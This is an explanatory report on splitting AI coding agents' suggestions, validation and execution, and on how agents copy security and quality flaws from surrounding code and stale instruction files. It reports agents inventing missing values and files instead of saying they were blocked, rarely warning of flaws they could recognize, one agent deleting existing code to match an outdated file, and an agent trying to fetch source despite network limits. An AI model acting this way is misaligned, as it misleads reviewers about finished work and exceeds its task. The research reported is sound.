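# Separating suggestion, validation and execution in AI coding and operations assistants, and how bad patterns spread in poorly documented codebases

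## The three stages of an AI-assisted change

AI assistants for software work are language models with tools. A coding agent can read a repository (a software project's stored files and history), edit those files and run commands over many steps. An operations assistant diagnoses or changes running systems such as servers, databases and cloud accounts. *Agentic Much?* (2026) reports that coding agents appeared in 2024 and that their use grew rapidly in 2025. It found traces of them in 22% to 29% of 128,018 projects on the hosting site GitHub in February 2026.

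An AI-assisted change has three stages: the assistant proposes it, a person or program checks it, and it takes effect. An organization can let one program carry out all three stages or assign each to a different person or program with its own permissions.

The choice now affects most programmers. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by a maker of programming software, found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% used them daily. The share of code that agents write is less clear. Google's *Cloud Next ’26* (2026) reported that AI generated 75% of the company's new code in April, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving the code. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) bases its figure of about 30% of merged code on developers' own estimates at more than 500 organizations.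 Such numbers can't be averaged into an industry figure because their populations and definitions differ, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) explains.

Public repositories give a lower, incomplete count. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, studied projects with at least one commit (a saved change) that they could attribute to AI. In those projects, AI commits rose from 1.6% of non-bot activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Many agents work under the programmer's own name and leave no mark. In an earlier snapshot, a search for the account of one agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, found 28,154 commits, while several methods together found 850,157.

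The human role has changed as the tools have changed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an earlier description of this shift from "human-authored, agent-assisted" work to "agent-authored, human-reviewed" work.

### How text becomes an action

A language model reads text, called its context, and produces more text. The context includes the user's request, code, documents, the output of earlier commands, and often an instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which holds directions for coding agents in that repository. The model's output changes nothing by itself. A surrounding program, the harness, gives the model a list of tools and their parameters. When the model writes a tool's name and parameter values in the right format, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The model then continues from the longer context, and this loop can run for hundreds of steps.

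Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) reproduce the record of one such run in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They asked an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to fill in a missing part of one file in OpenSC, an open-source project for smart cards. The agent's first two tool calls brought more than 400 lines of source code and search results into its context. Its third call printed parts of two neighboring files for other makes of card, searched the folder for similar code, and listed the target file's history. The request mentioned none of this. Reading neighboring files shows an agent how a project's code is written, but it can also spread flaws. Sun and colleagues found that agents write vulnerable code more often when the existing code is insecure.

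A developer can add a check between the model's text and the tool's action. AWS's guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes two ways to do this. With "user confirmation", the agent pauses before a particular function and passes the function's name and parameter values to the application, which asks the user whether to proceed. With "return of control", the application receives the call and can check it, change its parameters or reject it.

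An operations assistant runs on the same loop with different tools, which might search error logs, query a database or restart a server. A coding agent usually edits a copy of the project, so a bad edit does no harm until someone merges it, but a command that deletes a database table acts directly on the original unless someone has set up a copy. AWS therefore sorts operations by risk. Its baseline allows read-only operations without human approval, requires one reviewer for low-risk writes, and requires stricter approval for data deletion, financial transactions and messages to outsiders.

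Many assistants now do both coding and operations work. Over seven months, Anthropic saw Claude Code usage shift toward deploying and running code, while the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half.

### Suggestion, validation, approval and execution

A *suggestion* is a proposed change or command that has had no effect outside the assistant's workspace, even if producing it took a lot of work. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, for example, each run took place in a fresh container, an isolated environment where the agent could build and run code without affecting a real project.

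*Validation* is checking whether a suggestion is correct and safe, which tools, another model or a person can do. *Approval* is a decision by someone with authority that a particular change may go ahead. The same person often does both with a single click, so the two are easy to confuse. Aalto University's *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation*, a unit of course material on language models, states that "review checks quality, while approval preserves authority." Even if a change to a payments database passes every test, the database's owner can refuse it because the accounts close that night. A manager can also approve a change that nobody has examined, but that approval records little more than the manager's name.

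*Execution* is the step where a change takes effect, such as merging code, deploying it or altering a database. Aalto University gives the example of a support assistant that drafts replies and creates tickets. Suggestion and execution become a single step if the program creates a ticket as soon as the model mentions one, but they stay separate if it prints the draft and waits for the operator to confirm it.

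In practice, credentials keep the stages separate. A *credential* is a key, token or role that lets its holder act on a system. An agent with a credential for production (the live system that users and data depend on) can execute changes, even if company policy allows it only to suggest them. In one of the AWS designs, the workflow instead pauses and sends a token to a separate approval application. The reviewer decides there, and the application, which holds the credentials, signals the workflow to continue or fail.

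### Separation of duties

The idea of dividing a task so that no one person controls all of it comes from accounting. A clerk who can both approve an invoice and pay it can invent a supplier and pay the money to himself. If one employee approves invoices and another makes the payments, they would have to collude to commit the same fraud. *AC-5*, a guide from the security vendor UpGuard, still explains the principle in terms of sensitive transactions, which one person should not be able to both initiate and approve.

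Computer security adopted the principle as *separation of duties*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists it as control AC-5 in Special Publication 800-53, its catalog of security controls. According to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an organization must identify and document the duties it wants to separate and define access authorizations that support the separation. NIST's stated aim is to limit the abuse of authorized privileges and reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion." One of its examples is that the people who administer access controls should not also administer the audit functions. Organizations enforce the separation through other controls in the catalog, including those on account management and access control (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, *NIST 800-53 AC-5*), so a written policy alone would not satisfy AC-5.

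In software, the usual division is between writing a program and putting it into service. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* assigns development, testing and system administration to different people. P-SSCRM's *G.3.2 Separation of duties*, part of a framework for managing software supply chain risk, suggests denying contracted developers permission to move their own code into production.

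Ordinary software change management has similar stages. A programmer makes changes on a branch, a separate line of the project's history, and then opens a *pull request* to submit them for review before merging. A server runs automated tests on the proposed code, and a colleague reads it. Many teams configure the repository to block the merge until the tests pass and the colleague approves. The team then often deploys the change in steps, first to a test environment, then to a small share of users, and then to everyone. If errors rise, the team stops and restores the previous version. This process predates coding agents, and an agent can take the programmer's place without any change to it.

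AC-5 fits less closely than it appears to, though, because it is meant to stop dishonest insiders. It works because a second person has no reason to join in. An agent that copies a bad setting from the next folder has no dishonest intent, and a second party helps against that kind of error only if its judgment is independent. A second model that works from the same files may accept the same setting even if it has separate credentials, and so may a colleague who has used the setting for years.

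### One change, made twice

Suppose a company runs an online shop. Its repository holds five services, for orders, billing, shipping and so on, and all five connect to the database through the same role, `shop_admin`, which can read, change and delete every table. Someone set up the role when there was only one service, and no document explains why the others use it. This is a *fragile configuration*, a setting that works now but fails or does wide damage when conditions change. An employee asks an assistant to add a reporting service that emails a summary of sales every Monday. The new service only needs to read two tables.

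In the first version, one agent does everything with the employee's own credentials. It opens the billing service to see how services connect to the database and copies the connection settings, including the `shop_admin` role, which can do everything. It writes the report code and some tests. The tests pass, as they would with any role broad enough to avoid permission errors. The agent merges the code and runs the deployment command. The report arrives on Monday and is correct.

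It created two hazards. During the work, the agent could change the live database, so a command meant to clear out test data could have emptied the orders table by mistake. That hazard ends when the agent stops, but the second remains in production because the reporting service can now delete every table in the shop's database. If a bug in the service's date filter lets an attacker inject database commands, the attacker can destroy the company's records. A suitably narrow role would have exposed only two tables of sales data.

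In the second version, the company splits the work between holders of different credentials.

| Stage | Who acts | What the credential permits |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Coding agent | Read the repository, write to its own branch, open a pull request |
| Validation | Test server | Run the proposed code against a throwaway database |
| Approval | Owner of the shop's services | Approve or refuse the pull request |
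| Execution | Deployment program | Deploy approved code to production in steps, and log each step |

The misdirected command can no longer reach the orders table because the agent has no credentials for the live database. If the new service crashes, it crashes in the test environment or during the first step of the rollout. The log records who approved the change and when it went out.

The copied role may still reach production. The tests pass for the same reason as before. In the pull request, the line with `shop_admin` matches a line in each of the other five services, and the owner, who may have written those lines, has little reason to question it. A tired owner is even less likely to do so, and AWS warns that sending every agent action to a person leads to rubber-stamp approvals. Once the owner approves the change, the deployment program deploys exactly what was approved. Production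 then has a sixth service that can delete everything, even though every stage worked as designed.

A rule on the test server could have rejected any new service that uses `shop_admin`, or the owner could have asked why a sales report needs permission to delete orders. Separating the stages creates points where someone can stop the change, but somebody has to know that the existing pattern is wrong to write that rule or ask that question. In a poorly documented repository, that knowledge may have left with the person who set up the role.

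Two questions therefore need separate answers. Does splitting suggestion, validation and execution prevent harm that a single agent with full powers would have caused? And can a flaw the agent copied from the codebase still pass through all three stages?

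## How assistants copy flaws from existing code

In the online shop described above, an agent gave a reporting service permission to delete every table because five older services already had it. This is an example of *pattern propagation*, in which a flaw in existing code, documents or settings reappears in newly generated work. Most experiments on it involve security flaws in source code, because researchers can test for these flaws by attacking the finished program.

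Assistants copy flaws because language models write text that fits its context, an ability that programmers want. If every function in a project reports errors through one shared routine, a good assistant's new function should do so too. Models learn this from public code, where the files of one project tend to share mistakes as well as style. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) suggested that vulnerable database code in a project is the strongest predictor of more vulnerable database code there. If so, a model trained to predict code would write more vulnerable database code in a project that already contains some.

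A missing safety check is also easy to mistake for a convention. When a programmer forgets to check the length of an input, nothing in the file shows that the check is missing. A model given three similar functions without the check has three consistent examples of how the project handles input. To add the check, it has to treat the omission as an error, and the user's request usually gives it no reason to.

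### Earlier experiments on code completion

Before coding agents, most assistants completed code at the programmer's cursor. Pearce and colleagues tested one of them, GitHub Copilot, on a function that removes an email address from a database. The danger was SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input field and the program runs them. With the original prompt, 6 of 25 valid completions were vulnerable. The researchers then added one other database function above the code to be completed. None of 18 completions was vulnerable when the added function was safe, but 17 of 18 were when it was unsafe. Asking for the work "in a secure manner" did not help, as 10 of 25 completions were vulnerable. The test covered one function and one type of flaw, but no other change to the prompt had as large an effect.

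Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, asked models to complete functions whose beginnings contained a potential bug. CodeGen-16B solved 68.9% of problems from correct beginnings but only 4.4% from buggy ones. Much of that drop may have little to do with copying. A smaller version of the model solved 54.9% from correct beginnings and 3.1% from buggy ones. When the researchers attached the endings it had written for buggy beginnings to correct ones, 40.8% worked, so the model had often written a sound ending but left the original bug in place. On a second set of problems, however, the same swap hardly helped.

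Assistants can copy flaws even from code that doesn't run. Programmers often disable old code by turning it into a comment, and Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Comment Traps*, found such comments in 85% of 6,403 popular Python repositories. They took 1,000 files in which a scanner had found a defect, moved the defective lines into a nearby comment, and had Copilot and a similar tool, Cursor, fill the gap. Without the comment, the tools reproduced the defect in 394 to 589 of the 1,000 files, depending on the tool and model. The comment raised that count by more than 20% on average and, in the worst case, from 416 to 658. The effect persisted when the researchers deleted half of the comment or tagged it as vulnerable. Telling the tools not to refer to the commented-out code reduced defects by only 5% to 22%. The test gave the tools an unusually strong hint, since the comment contained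 the exact lines that had been removed.

Newer editors also offer next-edit suggestions, which propose the programmer's next change based on recent activity. In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave contexts containing flaws to Zeta, an openly available next-edit model. It repeated an unsafe database query from the edit history in 33% of runs. In every run it copied unsafe file handling from test code into production code, and in every run it restored a password that the programmer had typed and then deleted. These rates do not show how much the flawed context contributed, since Zeta also suggested weak cryptography in 90% of runs when the context contained no bad example of it.

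In all these experiments, the researchers or the editor decided what the model read. A coding agent finds its own files and works over many steps, so it could ignore a bad example or notice that it is bad. Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested whether agents do either.

### The same task in secure and insecure repositories

Sun and colleagues gave agents identical tasks in paired repositories that differed only in the security of code related to the task. The basic request did not mention that code.

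Their more controlled experiment used web backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. They asked agents to build 24 small applications, such as a template library and a silent auction, in each of four programming frameworks, for a total of 96 tasks. The repository held up to five finished neighboring applications, which had other purposes and which the new application did not depend on. The researchers made a secure and an insecure version of each neighbor by adding or removing patches for specific flaws. As a baseline, the agents also did every task in a repository with no neighbors.

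The flaws fell into seven classes, including SQL injection, poorly protected passwords, and path traversal, in which a request makes the program open a file outside its proper folder. The researchers ran prepared attacks on each finished application. For path traversal, they sent file paths disguised in several ways. They counted these attacks as successful only if the application read a marker file they had planted or wrote the attacker's content outside its folder.

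The other experiment used five real C and C++ projects: FFmpeg, Ghostscript, libxml2, OpenSC and c-blosc2. In these languages, a careless program can read or write outside the memory reserved for it, which may crash it or let an attacker take control. The researchers started from 20 known flaws of this kind. They removed the code around each flaw, described what the missing part should do without mentioning the danger, and asked an agent to write it. Each repository had a secure version, in which similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safeguard, and an insecure version, in which it did not.

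To test the result, the researchers built the project and ran it on an input known to crash the flawed program. Before involving any agent, they confirmed that this input crashed the original flawed code in both versions of the repository and did not crash the official fix in either. Their edits to the similar code could therefore affect the outcome only by influencing what the agent wrote.

Their main measure is the share of programs that are both correct and secure. A program scores 1 if it is correct and prepared attacks find none of the types of flaw that the task could involve. Otherwise, it scores 0. The measure is the average score over all tasks and repeated attempts. The attacks miss some flaws, so the true share of secure programs may be lower.

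### One bounds check, copied and omitted

The previous section described an agent's search through OpenSC, the smart-card project. The missing code had to build a file path by copying the parent folder's path and adding a two-byte identifier. OpenSC stores the path in a fixed amount of memory. If the parent's path already fills that space, the two extra bytes are written past its end.

A neighboring file does the same job for another make of card, MyEID. In the secure repository, that file contained a bounds check, which confirms that the data will fit before the program writes it. Shortened and with explanatory comments, the code looks like this:

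```c
*p = profile->df_info->file->path;            /* start with the parent's path */
if (p->len >= SC_MAX_PATH_SIZE - 2) { ... }   /* stop if two bytes won't fit */
p->value[p->len++] = (u8) (file->id / 256);   /* add the first byte */
```

The agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, read the MyEID file and reported that it was "applying that block verbatim". The block included the check, and the test input did not crash the program. In the insecure repository, the MyEID file lacked the `if` statement, so the same model copied the routine without a check, and the test input crashed the program. Sun and colleagues chose these two runs as an illustration. In both, the agent found the nearest working example and followed it, as an experienced programmer might in an unfamiliar project.

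### How much the surrounding code mattered

Sun and colleagues tested GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the backend tasks, and added Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra for the C and C++ tasks. The table gives differences in the share of correct and secure programs when the request included no advice about style or security.

| Comparison | Average difference (percentage points) | Range across models |
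|---|---|---|
| Backend: insecure neighbors against no neighbors | −3.4 | −2.1 to −4.5 |
| Backend: secure neighbors against no neighbors | +4.4 | +1.4 to +9.0 |
| Backend: secure against insecure neighbors | 7.8 | about 5 to 12.5 |
| C/C++: secure against insecure repository | 35.4 | 25.0 to 49.0 |

The loss from insecure neighbors in the backend tasks is small. Each agent wrote 288 programs per condition, so a loss of 3.4 points is about ten programs. Opus 5's loss of 2.1 points is about six, which could be due to chance. But all three agents did worse with insecure neighbors than with none, and all three did better with secure ones. Both effects were also stronger with five neighbors than with one when the request told agents to follow the existing style. Chance is unlikely to explain all these results together.

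Secure examples helped somewhat more than insecure ones hurt. GPT-5.6 Sol had the widest gap, 12.5 points, of which 9.0 came from secure examples. A team that fixes its old code gets both effects, because it replaces insecure examples with secure ones.

The differences are much larger in C and C++. When the surrounding code was secure, 91% of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs passed both tests, compared with 42% when it was insecure. The gap of 35.4 points combines the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones, because the researchers could not remove the surrounding project to get a neutral baseline.

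They say the experiments' results differed because an agent had to read surrounding code to finish a C or C++ task but could write a backend without reading any. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in languages, types of flaw and method of selecting tasks, so they don't isolate that cause.

In further tests by Sun and colleagues, agents seem to have copied particular solutions to particular problems rather than becoming less careful about security in general. The researchers first gave agents insecure neighboring code whose flaws could not occur in the new application. The security of the new code changed only slightly, and in different directions for different agents, even when they were told to follow the existing style. When the neighboring code contained only one type of flaw, that type became more common in the new code and others changed little. The clearest increases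 were in poorly protected passwords, path traversal and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser.

### Instructions about style and security

A developer's obvious remedy is to tell the agent what to do about existing code. Sun and colleagues tried three instructions:

- Explore the existing code and "follow the same structure and code style".
- "Be careful when using existing code, and don't bring in bugs from it."
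- "Follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities."

The style instruction made insecure existing code more harmful and secure existing code more helpful. In the backend tasks, insecure neighboring code lowered GLM 5.3's result by 4.5 points without the instruction and by 9.0 points with it. In the C and C++ tasks, the instruction widened the gap between secure and insecure repositories for all five models, to between 39 and 55 points. In a project with old security flaws, an instruction file that asks for a uniform style can therefore make the agent's new code less safe, even though teams have good reasons to want that uniformity.

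The warning to be careful had the opposite effect, narrowing the gap for every model in the C and C++ tasks. In the backend tasks with insecure neighbors, it brought Opus 5 back to its level with no neighbors and helped GLM 5.3 somewhat, but GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than with no instruction. The warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbors, compared with the style instruction. It seems to have made the agents rely less on existing code of any quality, whereas a developer would want them to disregard only the bad code.

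The general security reminder substantially improved the backends that agents wrote without neighboring code. Insecure neighbors still made all three agents do worse, while secure ones now helped little or not at all. In the C and C++ tasks, the reminder raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 100% in secure repositories but only 68% in insecure ones. With either the warning or the reminder, all five models still had gaps of 11 to 32 points between secure and insecure repositories.

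A security reminder takes only one sentence to write, and it clearly helped, unlike the similar phrase in the 2021 Copilot experiment. Developers should use it, but they can't rely on it to keep old flaws out of new code. None of these instructions was about a particular flaw. A more specific rule, such as "check that a path fits before adding to it", might work better, but only against flaws that are already known.

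### Recognizing a flaw without avoiding it

Sun and colleagues tested whether the agents copied flaws because they could not recognize them. They took vulnerable programs that three of the models had written in insecure C and C++ repositories, then continued the original conversations by asking each model to review its code and say whether it contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of these reviews, with rates from 64.2% for Opus 5.5 to 75.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

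The agents rarely warned developers about the flaw unasked. Opus 5.5 warned of it in its final message for 11.8% of its vulnerable programs, and Opus 5 did so for 5.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did.

In a separate copy of each conversation, the researchers asked the agent why it had written the code that way. In 76.5% of the answers, the agent said it had followed another part of the project that contained a similar flaw. These answers are weak evidence, because a model can give a plausible reason that had no part in what it did. The paired repositories are better evidence, because when the researchers changed only the similar code, the agents' programs changed with it.

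Sun and colleagues asked the review question only about programs they already knew were vulnerable, so they did not measure false alarms. Asking whether code contains bugs invites the agent to find some, and the same question about sound code might also have produced a list of defects. The 69.9% figure is therefore the share of real flaws that a review caught. Developers, who have to investigate each report, also need to know how often a reported flaw is real. A later section covers separate review of generated code.

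Lack of knowledge still cannot fully explain the flaws. In most of the cases reviewed, the model wrote the flawed code even though it could describe the flaw when asked. A stronger model with more security knowledge would not necessarily write safer code, because it has to apply that knowledge while writing the code.

### Limits of the ETH Zurich experiments

The 35.4-point gap comes from tasks chosen to make copying possible. Sun and colleagues began with 1,507 known flaws and kept the 804 whose official fix changed a single function. A search found sufficiently similar code elsewhere in the project for 253 of them. Because manual review was slow, they examined only about 50 of these and kept 20. Many programming tasks have no similar code elsewhere in the repository, so the average effect across everyday work is probably much smaller. The backend result suggests how small it can be when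 agents do not need the old code.

In the C and C++ tests, the researchers also counted a program as correct if the project built. They did not test whether the new code did its job, so an implementation that rejected every input would have counted as correct and secure. The same standard applied to both versions of the repository, so it does not explain the gap between them, but it may inflate the absolute scores.

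The results are also harder to interpret because all five projects are public and the models may have seen them in training. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the original source code in half of its runs and failed only because the researchers had cut off network access. GLM 5.3's written reasoning referred to remembering the original code in 64% of runs. Nobody knows whether the remembered versions contained the flaws or the fixes. The surrounding code still made a large difference, whatever the models remembered.

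Finally, each agent made only one change. The researchers suggest that a copied flaw could serve as an example for the next agent, so that flaws multiply, but they did not test a sequence of changes. A later section covers the evidence on whether flaws build up over time.

### Ordinary quality flaws

Most bad patterns in a codebase are overlong functions, duplicated logic and unclear names. There is less evidence on whether agents copy these than on whether they copy security holes.

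Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, used a similar paired design. They work for SonarSource, which sells a tool for finding quality problems in code. They built six pairs of repositories that behaved identically but differed in how many problems the tool reported. In one pair, it reported 94 problems in the clean version and 2,825 in the messy one. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each of 33 tasks ten times in each version, for a total of 660 runs.

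The agent's solutions passed about the same share of tests in messy repositories (92.1%) as in clean ones (91.3%). In clean repositories, however, the agent used 7% to 8% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. These reductions varied widely, and on 11 of the 27 tasks designed to expose a difference, the agent read more text in the clean version.

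None of Trivedi and Schmitt's ten measures recorded whether the agent's own code was clean, so their result is not evidence against copying. An agent could have copied every bad pattern in the messy repositories and still passed the tests, just as a backend with a security hole can pass all its functional tests. The experiment shows that messy code makes an agent less efficient without much affecting whether the work succeeds, but it leaves open whether the agent copies the flaws into new code.

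Ordinary flaws may spread at least as easily as security flaws, judging by the commented-out code experiment by Huang and colleagues. Only 207 of its 1,000 defects were security vulnerabilities, while 340 were maintainability problems, which make code harder to change later. The tools reproduced security vulnerabilities at a lower rate than some other kinds of defect. The highest rate was for problems of modularity, meaning how a program divides its work into parts, though the sample held only 20 of those. The two models tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current agents.

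*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) reports that agents often ignore functions that a project already has and write their own versions. If an agent imitates a flawed function instead of calling it, the project then has two copies of the flaw to fix.

### Tests by other researchers

Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) came closest to an independent replication in *A.S.E 2.0*. They built 145 tasks from real vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects and seven programming languages. As in the C and C++ experiment, they removed the code around a known flaw and had a model rewrite it without telling it that security was at stake. Their checks were stricter, because each program had to pass functional tests that a program rejecting every input would fail, and then withstand a real exploit.

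For their main comparisons, Yu and colleagues chose the context themselves and changed one element at a time across six models. Adding one insecure example raised the share of working but vulnerable programs by 6.3 percentage points, even when the context also contained the correct safeguard. Removing the safeguard lowered the share of secure programs by up to 8.1 points. Security-related text from another project had almost no effect, much like the inapplicable flaws in the ETH Zurich study. The results agree in direction with those of Sun and colleagues, and are closer in size to their backend result than to their C and C++ result. The original repository already contained an insecure example in 74 of the 145 tasks.

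The effect of a single bad example varies widely between experiments. In the Copilot test by Pearce and colleagues, one unsafe function raised vulnerable completions from 6 of 25 to 17 of 18, a far larger change than the 6.3 points in Yu and colleagues' study. The Copilot test covered one function, used a 2021 model and included no safe example in the prompt. Yu and colleagues used newer models and left the correct safeguard in the context, which may account for part of the difference.

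A good example in the codebase can help only if it is in the model's context. Yu and colleagues based one of their tasks on libjpeg-turbo, an image library in which a GIF with a width of zero could make the program divide by zero. The library's readers for other image formats already rejected such images. When the context lacked those checks, GPT-5.4 wrote code that passed the functional tests but was vulnerable to the exploit in every run. When the context included the check from one other reader, the model copied it, and its code was secure in every run. Coding agents have to find such code themselves, and across 1,305 recorded runs they came across the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36%.

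## What missing or outdated documentation does to suggestions

An agent can learn from code how a project works, but rarely why it works that way. In the online shop from the first section, no file explains why five services share the `shop_admin` role. One accurate sentence of documentation might have stopped the agent from copying the shared role. For any given pattern, an agent may find no documentation, correct documentation, or documentation that contradicts the code.

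In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested how written standards affect agents' coding choices. Each convention in their tasks had a better and a worse form, such as storing money as whole cents or as decimal fractions that introduce rounding errors. When a written standard agreed with good existing code, agents chose the better form in 100% of decisions. When they had only the good code, they chose it in 33%. When a standard demanded the worse form, they never chose the better one. The researchers scored 3,385 decisions, and the 100% and 0% results held in every trial. The 33% figure probably depends on which conventions they picked, because models use some forms by default, but a wrong standard still did more damage than no standard.

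### When nothing is written down

An agent without documentation works from the code and from what its model learned in training, which is enough for many tasks. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, across five settings and two model families, added documentation stopped helping once the agent could read the source code. In one comparison, agents solved one task only when they had a compact description and five only when they didn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

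Training helps only with software the model has seen. Mohammadi and colleagues asked models to update a program for a new version of Pydantic, a public Python library, without letting them open any files. In 32 of 36 trials, the updated program passed the same 53 of 79 tests. After the researchers renamed everything in the library's interface, the updated program passed the same 24 tests in 66 of 70 trials. A company's private code is more like the renamed library, since no model has memorized it.

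Some facts are in neither the code nor the model's memory. To simulate this, the researchers built tasks that depended on random values, each stored in its own file, and then removed some of the values. In a typical run, each missing value caused exactly the four tests that relied on it to fail. Agents often guessed instead of stopping. With all eight values missing, Claude Opus reported that it was blocked in all eight runs, Claude Sonnet in two of eight, and GPT-5, running in OpenAI's Codex CLI, in none of eight. In one run, an agent created all eight missing files and carried on. When an agent reports a missing value, the team can supply it, but an invented value looks like finished work to a reviewer.

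The purpose of `shop_admin` is one such fact. An agent can read what the role permits, but not that its creator never meant it for a reporting service.

### Whether instruction files help

Many teams try to fill such gaps with an instruction file. Two studies from early 2026 tested whether these files help, and their results appear to conflict.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written instruction files. It also used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of problems from popular projects, which had no such files. Each agent worked without a file, with an AI-generated file and, where one existed, with the developers' own file. Compared with no file, the share of tasks solved with generated files was 0.5 percentage points lower on SWE-bench Lite and 2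 points lower on the 138 tasks. With the developers' files, it was 2.4 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant. Generated files did raise the cost of a task, by 20% to 23% on average, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

The files did affect how the agents worked. The agents used uv, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code. But a description of the repository's layout did not lead them any sooner to the files they needed to change.

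Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, instead found that the files reduced running time and output tokens. They had Codex recreate 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median number of output tokens fell by 17%. They did not test whether the code was correct, but they looked over 50 of the results for obvious failures.

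The results conflict partly because the teams measured different things. Gloaguen and colleagues measured the total cost of a run. In the study by Lulla and colleagues, median output tokens fell, but median input tokens, which make up most of the total, rose by 3%. Lulla and colleagues also used smaller tasks, with at most 100 changed lines, and kept only instruction files that described the project, its structure and its conventions. A file's content affects its cost. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed testing advice from generated files, one agent's average cost on the new tasks fell from $0.47 to $0.37, with no significant change in success.

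These differences don't settle the matter. Lulla and colleagues suspect that the files save time by reducing how much agents search the repository, but Gloaguen and colleagues measured that search and found that the files didn't shorten it. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) adds that the efficiency study did not control for how the file's content reached the agent. A team can reasonably expect an agent to obey its instruction file, but not to solve noticeably more tasks because of it.

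Instruction files may help more where a project has little other documentation. In a further test, Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation from the repositories, including READMEs and example code. Generated instruction files then raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files.

However, documentation generated from flawed code can repeat its flaws. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found that comments generally helped models fix bugs. Comments generated from the buggy code did not help, and some models did slightly worse with them, because the comments described the bug as intended behavior. A team that asks an agent to document an old codebase runs the same risk. In the online shop, the agent might write that services connect as `shop_admin`, which is accurate but would turn an old shortcut into an instruction.

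### When the instruction file contradicts the code

Suppose a team switches from printing messages to logging them, but leaves the line "Use print() for progress messages" in its instruction file. Every agent that starts work there receives the old rule and then reads code that breaks it.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects with conflicts like this one, in which the code consistently used one convention and the instruction file specified another. The projects covered 16 kinds of convention. In about half of the cases, they swapped the two conventions so that a model's own preferences could not explain the result. They asked Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running on GPT-6 Sol, to add a feature to each project.

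When the instruction file conflicted with the existing code, the agents followed the file in 90.1% of 720 choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway, though less than half the time on conventions for money and configuration. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote the existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

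Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The harness presents the instruction file as an instruction, while code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that a sentence hidden in a web page or file can't take control of the agent. This protection also gives an outdated instruction priority over current code.

As a remedy, they instructed the agent to follow the existing code when documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. They put this one-sentence instruction in the user's instruction file, which applies to every project. Agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices and reported conflicts in all 160 runs. Codex CLI stopped rewriting old code, and every run passed its tests. The result fits Xu and Wu's explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model that preferred the documentation for some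 other reason might also follow a direct instruction to prefer the code.

In practice, the code is not always right. Xu and Wu studied only projects in which the file, rather than the code, was outdated. If the old code is insecure and the document contains the correct rule, an agent following their sentence would copy the insecure code. In the experiments described earlier, Sun and colleagues found that an instruction to follow existing style made insecure code more harmful.

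Agents' tendency to follow documentation can also help a team. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 39 trials in which a written standard contradicted working code, and agents followed the standard on every contested decision, whether it was better or worse than the code. A specific, correct rule such as "new services must not use `shop_admin`" might therefore stop an agent from copying the five existing services. This is a reasonable expectation rather than a measured result, because the trials tested coding conventions, not permissions.

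### Stale commands and folders

A document can also name a file or command that no longer exists, but the agent then usually gets an error, which makes the mistake easier to recover from. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three real examples of outdated instructions from open-source projects: a test command, a procedure for adding a component, and the location of a piece of code. Two Claude models fixed 22 bugs across 732 runs, with the outdated line left in place, corrected or removed. The table shows how many runs used the outdated path.

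| Outdated line | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

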